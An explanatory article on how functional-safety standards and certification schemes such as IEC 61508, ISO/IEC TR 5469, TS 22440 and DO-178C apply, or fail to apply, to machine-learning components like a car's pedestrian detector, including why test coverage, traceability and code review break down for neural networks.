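# Why standards for AI lag behind its use in safety-critical transport and infrastructure

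## What do certification, dependability and trustworthiness mean?

A safety-critical function is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm. Car brakes perform such a function, as do aircraft flight controls, the signals that keep two trains off the same stretch of track and the relays that cut off a faulty power line. Before one of these goes into service, its maker normally has to show that it is safe enough, and in many industries a public authority or an independent body examines the evidence and issues a certificate. Technical standards set out how to produce that evidence. Engineers wrote most of them for mechanical parts, electronics and hand-written software.

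In machine learning, developers collect data and let an algorithm fit a program to it. The resulting program is called a learned component, and its behaviour comes from the data instead of from written rules. Cars on sale today contain learned components, and developers are bringing them into aircraft, railways and power systems. The standards for certifying them are missing, unfinished or only advisory. Some of the trouble is technical, some is institutional, and a fair amount comes from safety engineers, standards committees and AI policymakers using several of the same terms to mean different things.

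### A network that detects people

A car might use a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network to detect people. The network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic, combining the image's pixel values with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It outputs a set of boxes marking parts of the image, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its contents resemble a person. Ordinary software compares each score with a threshold, say 0.6, and applies the brakes when a box in the car's path scores above it.

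The weights come from training. People first draw a box around every person in a large collection of street images. The network starts with random weights, so its first outputs are useless. For each batch of images, a training algorithm measures how far the output is from the human labels, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the output mostly matches the labels, although nobody has written down what a person looks like. Developers then test the network on images they kept out of training to estimate whether it generalises, meaning that it also works on new images.

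Inference means running the trained network on new images. Developers of safety-related products normally freeze the weights first, so the network does not change while the car drives. The network can miss a person, or it can mistake a shadow for a person, in which case the car may brake hard in front of a lorry. Lowering the threshold for reporting a person reduces misses but increases false alarms.

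Whether the network is good enough depends on where the car drives. Its makers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as city streets in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. The training images, the tests and any safety claim all refer to that domain. The claim in this example doesn't apply at night, so the vehicle needs a way to detect that it has left the domain. Inside the domain, the claim has to cover every scene the car might encounter, and even a narrow list of conditions allows an enormous variety, including people carrying mattresses and children in pumpkin costumes.

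### From hazard to integrity level

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Automatic braking, for example, protects a pedestrian only if the camera, network, computer and brakes all work. A soft bumper also protects pedestrians, but it isn't part of functional safety because it doesn't depend on electronics. The field's parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the standards for cars, railways and process plants use versions of its procedure.

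Before considering the neural networks, a team lists the hazards of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a person or braking when nobody is there. The team rates the risk of each hazard by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, then compares that risk with the tolerable level. The safety function has to reduce the risk to that level. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, describes this order in a draft of IEC 61508, where the hazard and risk analysis determines the necessary functions and sets a target Safety Integrity Level (SIL) for the system that performs them.

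An integrity level sets the rigour required in every later step, based on how bad a failure would be. Engineers break the function down into requirements precise enough to check, and assign them to the camera, computer, software and brakes. One requirement might be a maximum time between a person stepping into the car's path and the brakes engaging. The engineers then gather evidence that the requirements are met, including failure calculations for the hardware, test results, design reviews and records of who checked what. In many industries they assemble this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Finally, an assessor examines the work, and must be more independent of the developers at higher integrity levels.

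IEC 61508 has four levels and two ways of expressing the target. Some functions lie idle for years, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and for these the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure at the moment of need. For functions in frequent or constant use the measure is dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, gives these bands from the standard's 2010 edition:

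| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Even the least strict limit for SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, means one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of continuous operation. The column that applies depends on how often the function has to act, not how often the computer runs. An automatic brake that backs up an attentive driver may have to act less than once a year, although its network processes every frame. In a driverless taxi, the same network is used for braking many times a day.

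The safety integrity level (SIL) a function needs depends on how often it may fail when called on. That limit is *h/d*, where *h* is the highest tolerable accident rate and *d* is the rate at which the dangerous situation arises. If the pressure in a vessel climbs too high once a year, and the plant's owner accepts one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown may fail once in 5,000 demands. That is a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which falls in SIL 3. In continuous operation, the hazard rate equals the rate of dangerous failures, according to the IEC text in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a support page from Omron, which makes industrial controls.

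Aviation has its own scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the failure conditions of large aeroplanes by their effects, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a maximum average probability per flight hour for conditions in each class. The maximum is on the order of 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, which significantly reduces the safety margin. It is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, for a catastrophic one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the 10⁻⁹ figure to an overall goal of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

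Meeting numerical safety targets gives the FAA some evidence that a design complies, but not necessarily enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and applicants must assume that single failures will happen, whatever their probability.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assigns Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D by scoring hazards rather than by bands of failure rates. A team scores each hazard on severity of injury, exposure (how much of the time the situation comes up) and controllability (whether the driver or someone else could still avert the harm). Top scores on all three give ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management suffices. In a driverless car, failing to brake for a pedestrian in town would probably get the top score on all three. An attentive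 driver makes the hazard more controllable, so the same network behind the same camera can end up with a lower level. Once the scores have set the level, ISO 26262 also suggests a failure-rate target for hardware, which at ASIL D is fewer than 10⁻⁸ random failures per hour.

### Random failures and systematic faults

Failure rates make sense for hardware because hardware fails more or less at random, as components corrode, overheat and wear. Nobody knows when a given chip will fail, but out of many thousands, a fairly predictable share fails each year. A systematic fault, by contrast, is a mistake in the specification, the design or the code. Every copy of the product contains it from the first day, and it causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Code does not wear out, so all software faults are systematic.

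A backup computer protects against random hardware failures, but not against a fault in a program that both computers run. If each computer has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. If the failures come from the shared program instead, both computers fail together and the probability stays at 10⁻⁴. Similarly, if a person detector misses someone in an image, a second copy given the same image will miss them too. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) explains that identical channels can protect against physical faults, but reproducible design faults require channels with separate designs.

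Assigning a rate to systematic faults would require estimating how many mistakes remain and how often circumstances trigger them, which many engineers thought impossible. According to *Software SILs*, an article in the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter, the integrity level was introduced as a substitute for such a probability and served partly as a label for a suitable set of development methods, with more demanding methods at higher levels.

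The FAA reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of testing. Engineers can find mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively, but they can't do this for complex or highly integrated systems, either because nobody can determine all the states or because there would be too many tests. Applicants may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show that they have identified and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have more severe effects. For aircraft software, the levels of rigor are called Development Assurance Levels (DAL) and run from A to E, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

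Practitioners disagree about how much safety the extra rigour brings. Better methods presumably leave fewer mistakes, but following SIL 3 methods does not demonstrate that a program's failure rate lies in the SIL 3 band. IEC 61508 deliberately avoids assigning probabilities to systematic failure. It uses a non-numerical grade, systematic capability, for how suitable a component is for a function at a given SIL. This approach assumes a written design that reviewers can inspect.

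### Dependability, and the wider word

Safety is only one of the things people want from such a system. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" means that even a detector that has never failed is not dependable until someone can give good reasons to expect it to keep working. Dependable systems may still fail, but under a second definition in the same paper, their failures must not be more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

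Dependability has five attributes. For the person detector, availability means that it is ready when the car sets off, and reliability means that it keeps working throughout the journey. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for people in and around the car. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, for instance to the stored weights. It has little to do with the "integrity" in SIL, which concerns how likely a safety function is to perform when needed. Maintainability is the ability to be repaired and changed, including by retraining. These attributes can conflict, since keeping a car stationary makes it very safe but also unavailable.

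The paper also distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, words that people often use interchangeably. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is a departure from correct service. Suppose the training images contained hardly any wheelchair users. That gap is a fault, which lies dormant until a wheelchair user crosses in front of the camera. The network then computes too low a score, which is an error. When it reports an empty road, the network has failed. For the vehicle, however, the false report is only another fault, because a radar may still detect the person. The vehicle fails if nothing detects the person and it drives on.

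In this vocabulary, a system fails when it departs from its intended purpose, so it can meet its written specification and still fail if the specification is wrong. That possibility is hard to rule out for a detector whose only definition of "person" is a set of labelled photographs.

Avižienis and colleagues list four means to dependability: preventing faults (through strict programming rules), tolerating them (as in the radar example), removing them (through testing and repair) and forecasting them (by estimating how many remain and what they would do). Prevention and tolerance improve the service itself, while removal and forecasting mainly provide the grounds for confidence in it that a certifier needs.

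The same paper compared dependability with trustworthiness, as computer scientists then used the word, and found the two "essentially equivalent" in their goals. In AI policy, trustworthiness has since come to include fairness, transparency, privacy, human oversight and accountability as well as technical reliability, as in the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group drew up. A detector that finds every pedestrian may be dependable, but it is not trustworthy in the policy sense if the car sends images of their faces to an advertiser. The two ideas still overlap. A detector that misses children more often than adults is both unfair and a safety hazard, even if its average score is good.

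### Law, standards and certificates

According to the drafting rules shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, a standard does not itself oblige anyone to follow it, but a law or contract can require compliance by referring to it (ISO/IEC, 2021). In the European Union, once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the relevant law. Makers may choose another route, but they must then prove conformity without that presumption.

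In American aviation, the law is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness rules, which requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The FAA circular with the one-in-a-billion figure is a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a design meets the legal requirement, and does not have the force of law. Applicants may propose other methods, and the FAA may ask for more if following the circular does not satisfy the rule. If no accepted means of compliance covers a company's technology, the company can still comply with the law, but it has to devise its own method and persuade the regulator that the method works.

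ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the terms used for checking. The maker of a product is the first party, someone with a user's interest in it is the second, and a body independent of the maker and without such an interest is the third. When makers vouch for their own product, they issue a declaration. *Certification*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, reproduces the definition of certification as a third party's statement that a product, process or other object fulfils the specified requirements. A braking system, for example, can be certified. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a body that does the checking, such as a test laboratory, is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

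The term "certification" is used more loosely than it is defined. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists regulators that protect consumers as examples of second parties, yet aviation authorities issue certificates themselves. In practice, certification means a formal finding, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product, a process or an organisation meets stated requirements. It matters which of these a certificate covers, because a company may hold one for its management process while the detector it sells is uncertified. A statement of conformity is also not a legal guarantee, as a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation* states.

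### What a standards document can demand

ISO and IEC publish several types of document that look alike but differ greatly in force, depending on whether they may contain requirements. Under the drafting rules, a requirement uses "shall" and conveys "objectively verifiable criteria" that anyone claiming conformance must meet without deviation. A recommendation uses "should" and indicates a suitable course without excluding others. The procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026) set the voting rules for each type. In the table, "members" are the national standards bodies that take an active part in the committee.

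| Document | May it contain requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Usual reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | The subject is mature enough for broad agreement |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Yes | Two-thirds of members voting | The subject is still developing, or support for a full standard is lacking |
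| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Yes | Simple majority of members voting | The market needs something urgently |
| Technical Report (TR) | No | Simple majority of members voting | The committee wants to publish information, such as a survey of the state of the art |

A Technical Report is not allowed to contain recommendations or permissions either. It can describe every known method for testing a neural network, and a developer may learn a lot from it, but it contains no criteria that an assessor could use to pass or fail a product.

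A TS or a PAS gives an assessor something to check, but both are provisional. ISO publishes Technical Specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback, intending that they may later become full standards. Neither type may conflict with an existing International Standard, but competing specifications on the same subject are allowed, so two suppliers of person detectors could each conform to a published specification and meet different criteria. A PAS can last at most six years. If the committee hasn't converted it into another type of document by then, it lapses automatically, even though a car designed around it may still be on the road.

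## Which general standards cover AI in safety functions today?

As of December 2026, no published international standard common to all industries sets functional-safety requirements for learned components. Engineers have an old standard that barely mentions AI, a Technical Report that contains no requirements, and a management standard that isn't about products. Committees are still working on two more documents.

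| Document | Subject | Type | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Functional safety in general | International Standard | Current since April 2010 | Voluntary requirements, with almost nothing on AI |
| IEC 61508, third edition | The same | International Standard | Final vote closed on 13 November 2026 | None until publication |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Technical Report | Published in January 2024 | Information only |
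| ISO/IEC TS 22440, Parts 1 to 3 | The same | Technical Specification | In draft | None yet, but Part 1 is to contain requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | International Standard | Published in December 2023 | Voluntary requirements on the organisation |

Individual transport sectors also have their own documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, the draft ED-324 for aviation and a European software standard for railways.

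Many standards cover related subjects. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), written for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical applications, collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees on AI, information security and testing. It narrowed these to 28 relevant published standards and examined two closely, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2. Both deal with the robustness of neural networks, which is roughly whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. A system that detects people needs to be robust, but a robust system can still miss wheelchair users every time.

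### IEC 61508 and its next edition

The IEC (2010) published the current edition of IEC 61508 before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in images. The standard is voluntary and the EU has not harmonised it, but many contracts and industry standards refer to it.

Part 3, on software, contains tables that grade techniques for each stage of development. Each technique's grade depends on the SIL and ranges from "highly recommended" down to "not recommended". The table for software architecture includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which engineers usually report as graded "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A developer may still use a technique with that grade, but has to justify the choice and get the assessor's agreement.

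This line concerns AI that helps a running system predict or correct its own faults, so it doesn't ban all AI above SIL 1. A person detector, for example, interprets images and falls outside it. But according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI at all, and some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 also links machine learning to another line in the same table, "dynamic reconfiguration", because a robot that goes on learning in service changes its own weights. A detector with frozen weights doesn't fall under that line either, so it has to meet the ordinary software requirements, which the committee wrote for programs that people specify and code by hand.

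The IEC had released a committee draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 for comment by 2022, when Ladkin predicted on a mailing list of safety engineers that some of it would make people very unhappy (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). National committees voted on a revised draft in the first half of 2025. The IEC registered the final text of Part 3, which covers software, on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

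The new edition will not contain a method for certifying a neural network. The 2025 draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. The draft scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI put out for comment, sorts software into three technology classes taken from TR 5469. The standard would apply directly to Class I, and to Class II only in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft contains only a note that integrity levels can still apply to the hardware on which the software runs.

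### How TR 5469 classifies a person detector

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged as an Indian Standard that June. A supplier in India could therefore truthfully cite a national standard, even though the document sets no requirements to meet.

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as the network that detects a person and triggers the brakes.
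- A conventional safety function that keeps AI-controlled equipment safe. For example, a learned program might steer a warehouse robot while a laser scanner with ordinary software stops the robot whenever someone comes close.
- AI as a development tool, such as a language model that writes part of the braking software.

It then classifies each application on two scales. The usage level describes the job the AI does. In the table below, the definitions come from TR 5469 and the car examples are illustrations.

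| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The network detects a person and the car brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network reports a dirty camera lens to the workshop |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A language model writes code that triggers the brakes |
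| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A language model writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A learned cruise control keeps a longer distance, so the emergency brake has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it | A voice assistant runs on its own computer |

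The usage level is separate from the integrity level, because TR 5469 keeps the required level of functional safety the same whether or not a system contains AI. The hazard analysis still determines how reliable the braking has to be.

The technology class describes how well engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. In Class I, they can develop and review it using existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, they know of no methods that would achieve that reduction.

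The existing standards apply to Class I at every usage level, and to all three classes at Level D because the AI cannot affect the safety function there. For Class II at the other levels, TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers assemble from established risk-reduction concepts and the document's own literature review. For Class III at those levels, no suitable set was known in January 2024. The scheme also assumes that learning ends before the system goes into service, except at Level D.

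The person detector belongs at Level A1 if its output can apply the brakes without a human decision. It might move down to Level C if a radar-based brake reduced the risk to the tolerable level by itself and the network only added further protection, because a failure of the network would then not be critical to safety.

The class is harder to settle because of the trained model. TR 5469 splits a component into elements that can fall into different classes. The C++ libraries that do the network's arithmetic are Class I, because engineers can review them under IEC 61508-3 like any other code. The same should hold for the few lines of code that compare each score with the threshold of 0.6. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, however, deep-learning models are more likely to be Class II or III, and the weights of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse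 and verify.

To claim Class II, the makers would go through three stages: acquiring the data, training the model on it, and producing outputs. For each stage, they would state the properties they want, break these down into topics, choose methods for each topic and set acceptance criteria. At the data stage, one desirable property might be that the images represent everyone likely to cross the road within the operational design domain. Wheelchair users would be one topic, for which the method might be to test the network separately on images of them, and the criterion might be a maximum miss rate. The makers would then have to argue that meeting all the criteria keeps the vehicle's risk tolerable.

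TR 5469 provides this procedure but no miss rate. It also says the underlying requirement is hard to write, because "detect all pedestrians" is a clear goal but nobody can list every form a pedestrian might take. Standards for industrial person-detecting sensors offer a more modest approach. They define detection in terms such as a certain number of pixels or measurement samples that return a value within a stated tolerance. Engineers can trace that requirement whatever software the sensor uses.

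The detector is thus A1, and it is Class II if the argument holds and Class III otherwise. The class depends partly on the outcome of the safety work, although a developer would like to know it at the start. The same network might be Class II in a warehouse where everyone wears a reflective vest and Class III on a city street. Two suppliers could also classify similar detectors differently, and TR 5469 gives an assessor no grounds for overruling either, because it presents its scheme only as an example.

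### Turning guidance into requirements

TS 22440 is meant to provide those grounds. ISO/IEC started it as a single project, but on 6 May 2024 it closed that project and registered three parts instead: Part 1 for requirements, Part 2 for guidance and Part 3 for examples of application. According to a BSI notice, a joint working group writes them, with AI specialists from one committee and functional-safety specialists from the committee behind IEC 61508.

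Part 3 has reached the committee-draft stage, and the comment period on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 11 April 2026. Catalogue entries for Parts 1 and 2 show only that they were registered in 2024. These entries are probably out of date, because the same catalogue still lists Part 3 at the registration stage. Slides from a June 2026 workshop, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, list the document as a draft. ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

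Parts 1 and 2 have almost the same scope. Both cover properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 is to provide requirements on these subjects, for use alongside the applicable functional-safety standard. DIN lists Part 2 as guidance.

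Suppose Part 1 required developers to test a detector separately on every group of road users in the hazard analysis. Today, a supplier who skips such a test has only ignored useful information. Under Part 1, an assessor could record a nonconformity and refuse the certificate. A carmaker could also demand conformity in a purchase contract without writing its own criteria, and competing suppliers would have to produce comparable evidence.

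If the final text of IEC 61508-1 keeps the wording of the draft scope, TS 22440 will be more binding than most Technical Specifications, because developers will have to meet its additional requirements to claim conformity with IEC 61508 for Class II software. If the new edition comes out in early 2027 and TS 22440 is still a draft, they will need to comply with a document that has not yet been published.

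Turning advice into requirements also does nothing for Class III, where engineers lack the methods they would need to meet them. For Class II, a committee can easily require suppliers to justify their limit on the miss rate, but it will struggle to agree on one limit for warehouse robots, tractors and power stations. An assessor might then be able to fail a supplier that gives no justification, but would still have to judge whether a given justification is good enough.

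### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get certificates under one AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its responsibilities, procedures and records for handling AI. Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM hold certificates, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank. Private certification bodies carry out the audits, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies. In January 2026, BSI became the first body accredited under the scheme run by the UK's national accreditation service.

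An auditor assessing a supplier of person detectors against ISO/IEC 42001 would check whether the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assesses risks, documents its decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems, but would not measure how many pedestrians the detector misses. The standard sets no maximum failure rate or integrity levels, so a supplier with a mediocre detector could pass if it had identified the weakness and dealt with it according to its own procedures. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a buyer needs to check that the scope includes the team that built the product. CEPA notes that the certificates of AWS, Google and Microsoft apply to parts of their AI operations.

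The certificate still has some value as evidence, because a company that documents its decisions and follows up complaints will probably introduce fewer systematic faults or find them sooner. IEC 61508 also includes management requirements, but it ties them to a particular safety function with a target SIL and requires evidence about that function as well. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could support the part of a safety case about the supplier's organisation, but the claims about the detector would need separate evidence.

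In July 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published Europe's first standard for compliance with the EU AI Act. It also focuses on the organisation, covering how providers of high-risk AI systems structure and document their quality controls. It will count as a harmonised standard once the European Commission formally recognises it.

### AI tools that write or check safety software

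AI can also affect a safety function without being in the vehicle. If a language model writes the code that compares the detector's score with the threshold and reverses the comparison, the finished car contains the fault but not the model.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 already sets requirements for support tools, including compilers and programs for testing and debugging, according to the IEC summary of Part 3. It divides them into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can end up in the running program. T2 tools help with testing or verification, so they can miss a fault but cannot introduce one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the running program. By these definitions, an AI model that writes braking code is a T3 tool, and one that only writes tests for that code is a T2 tool.

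Developers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation, such as validation tests and a history of successful use. Compilers suit this rule fairly well because the programming language's definition specifies what they should do, the same input normally produces the same output, and one version may have thousands of users over many years. A language model has no comparable specification of the correct code for each request, and it may give different answers to the same request. A record of successful use is also weaker evidence once the supplier has replaced the model with a new version.

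When developers lack evidence about the tool, IEC 61508 lets them rely on measures that control the effects of its faults. In practice, they can treat generated code like code from a new colleague and review, analyse and test it to the standard required for the SIL, so that their confidence depends mainly on these checks rather than on the model.

The third edition devotes more space to tools. The IEC lists new requirements for "software off-line support tools" in Annex H. In the IEC's 2025 draft, the annex covers how to classify a tool in the context of its use, how to manage its versions, what its usage history can show and what evidence developers need. None of the annex's headings mentions AI. The accompanying draft definitions (IEC, 2025) make a distinction that is useful for AI tools, between direct verification of a tool's output, which depends on no other software tool, and indirect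 verification, which relies on other tools or takes place after developers have built the output into the system.

Engineers can verify generated code directly, by reading it line by line, or indirectly, by running automated tests on it. The difference matters most when one model has written both the code and the tests, because both may contain the same error about the requirement, and every test will then pass. Tests from a second model would help only if its mistakes were different. Reading the code avoids this problem but takes up much of the time the tool saved.

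TS 22440 is planned to include rules specific to AI tools, and the ELISA slides mention an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying them. Qualifying a tool means showing that developers can rely on its output without rechecking all of it by other means. Until ISO and IEC publish the appendix, developers have TR 5469's levels B1 and B2, which describe what an AI tool contributes to but set no threshold for trusting it.

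## Why do the existing safety standards not fit machine learning?

Software standards are meant to prevent and find mistakes. They assume that engineers can write down what a program should do, link each part of the code to that description and measure how much of the code their tests have run. They also assume that a reviewer can read the code, and that changing one part does not affect the rest. These assumptions hold for the ordinary program that compares a detector's score with a threshold, but mostly fail for the neural network that produces the score.

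Much of the published analysis comes from aviation, where the main software standard is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. An early and thorough example is *AFE 87* (2020), from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative at Texas A&M University. Specialists from Airbus, Boeing, six other companies, the FAA and NASA searched the literature, worked out a development process for learned components and studied monitors that could keep those components within bounds. They found a great deal of research on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. They concluded that the software and hardware that run a network should still meet the current guidance, but that this guidance is not enough for the network itself.

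### "Detect every person" is not a specification

Under DO-178C, developers refine requirements in steps until they are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them. For a braking controller, a final requirement might be that the program must send the brake signal when the car is less than 1.5 seconds from an obstacle. A tester can then work out whether the program should send the signal at any given distance and speed.

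The requirement "detect every person" cannot go through these steps. If the engineers define a person as an upright shape with a head, two arms and two legs, the definition leaves out someone crouching to tie a shoe and includes a mannequin in a shop window. The engineers would also have to decide how much of a person must be visible behind a parked car, and then define "arm" in terms of pixel values, which is the problem they wanted the network to solve.

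In practice, the training images take the place of the missing specification. AVSI considers them inadequate because the set may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the scenes the car will encounter. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that nobody can collect data for every combination of sensor inputs. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs, and some learning algorithms have trouble satisfying this assumption.

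Developers can write a statistical requirement instead, for example that the network must recognise 98% of people. Testers can check that, but the requirement doesn't specify which people the network may miss. If wheelchair users make up 1% of the test images, a network that misses all of them can still pass. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) point out in *ML meets aerospace* that engineers also have to show that missing the remaining 2% does not endanger anyone, including in scenes not in the test data.

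The same difficulty arises with much simpler functions. Luettig and colleagues built a system called ADIMA, which uses small neural networks to identify the LED connected to an aircraft computer from its electrical behaviour. One requirement was to return an error if someone connected anything else. To show that ADIMA met this requirement, the developers had to list everything else someone might connect, and they found no guidelines for judging whether the list was complete.

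### Tracing requirements to weights

Traceability lets reviewers follow each requirement to the code to confirm that the programmers left nothing out, and follow each piece of code back to a requirement to confirm that they added nothing unintended. If a braking program contained a rule about snow that no requirement mentioned, a reviewer would find it and ask what it was for.

A network can learn a rule that no one wrote. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. No single weight in the network represents snow. Each weight affects the result for many different images, and engineers usually can't say what it is for. AVSI notes that developers can extract all the weights and connections, but these do not describe the intended behaviour, so there may be no way to trace them back to requirements.

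With machine learning, developers can still trace a requirement as far as the training data. They can record that a requirement about wheelchair users led them to collect 5,000 images, and an assessor can check that the images exist and have correct labels. Training then uses those images together with all the others to adjust the same set of weights. Luettig and colleagues locate the gap in traceability between the data and the behaviour that training produces from it.

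### Full test coverage of a tiny network

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Suppose a hand-written program has a branch for objects taller than two metres, and no test includes such an object. The coverage report shows that the branch never ran. The engineer then looks for the reason, which may be a missing test, an incomplete requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

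A network with only two neurons is enough to show why this doesn't work for machine learning. Its inputs are the height *h* and width *w* of an object in metres. Each neuron computes a sum and replaces a negative result with zero:

- A = max(0, *h* − *w*)
- B = max(0, *h* + *w* − 1)
- score = 0.5A + 0.1B

The program reports a person if the score is above 0.6. Here are its results for four objects:

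| Object | Height and width (m) | A | B | Score | Report | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | 1.7 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 | Person | Yes |
| Cardboard box | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No person | Yes |
| Wheelchair user, from the side | 1.3 and 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.24 | No person | No |
| Wooden post | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.90 | Person | No |

The test with the adult is enough to run every line of the formulas, and it gives both neurons a value above zero. For more critical software, DO-178C also requires tests that take both outcomes of every decision. At DAL A, the strictest level, the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The program's decisions are whether a sum is negative and whether the score is above 0.6. Each has only one condition, and the box produces the opposite outcome from the adult in each, so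 these two tests satisfy even the DAL A criterion. The program passes both tests but still fails to detect the wheelchair user and brakes for the post.

Testing the wheelchair user would reveal the problem, but coverage is already 100% without that test, so the coverage report gives no reason to add it. Coverage doesn't detect bad weights either. If training had produced 0.05 instead of 0.5 in the last formula, the program would miss the standing adult too, but the test would still run every line of the arithmetic.

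A fairly short program can apply a real detector's millions of weights by repeating the same few operations. Within one image, some sums come out positive and others negative, so a single test can cover both outcomes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer state in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100% coverage of a neural network. Counting neurons instead of lines of code doesn't solve this. Luettig and colleagues report that studies have found neuron counts do not cover a network's behaviour the way line counts cover a conventional program's, and that nobody has settled on a measure of how much testing is enough.

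### What a reviewer cannot see

AVSI describes human review as a cornerstone of software assurance, especially at the higher levels. But reviewers can't find mistakes in a neural network by reading its weights. They might instead examine the training images, which catches wrong labels and badly drawn boxes. However, two images that look identical to a reviewer can produce different outputs from the network.

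Changes too small to see can add up and alter what a neural network detects in an image. For example, a neuron might add up a million pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.001 and lowering every other pixel by the same amount changes no pixel visibly. But each change increases the sum by one millionth, so together they raise it by 1, which can be enough to turn "person" into "no person".

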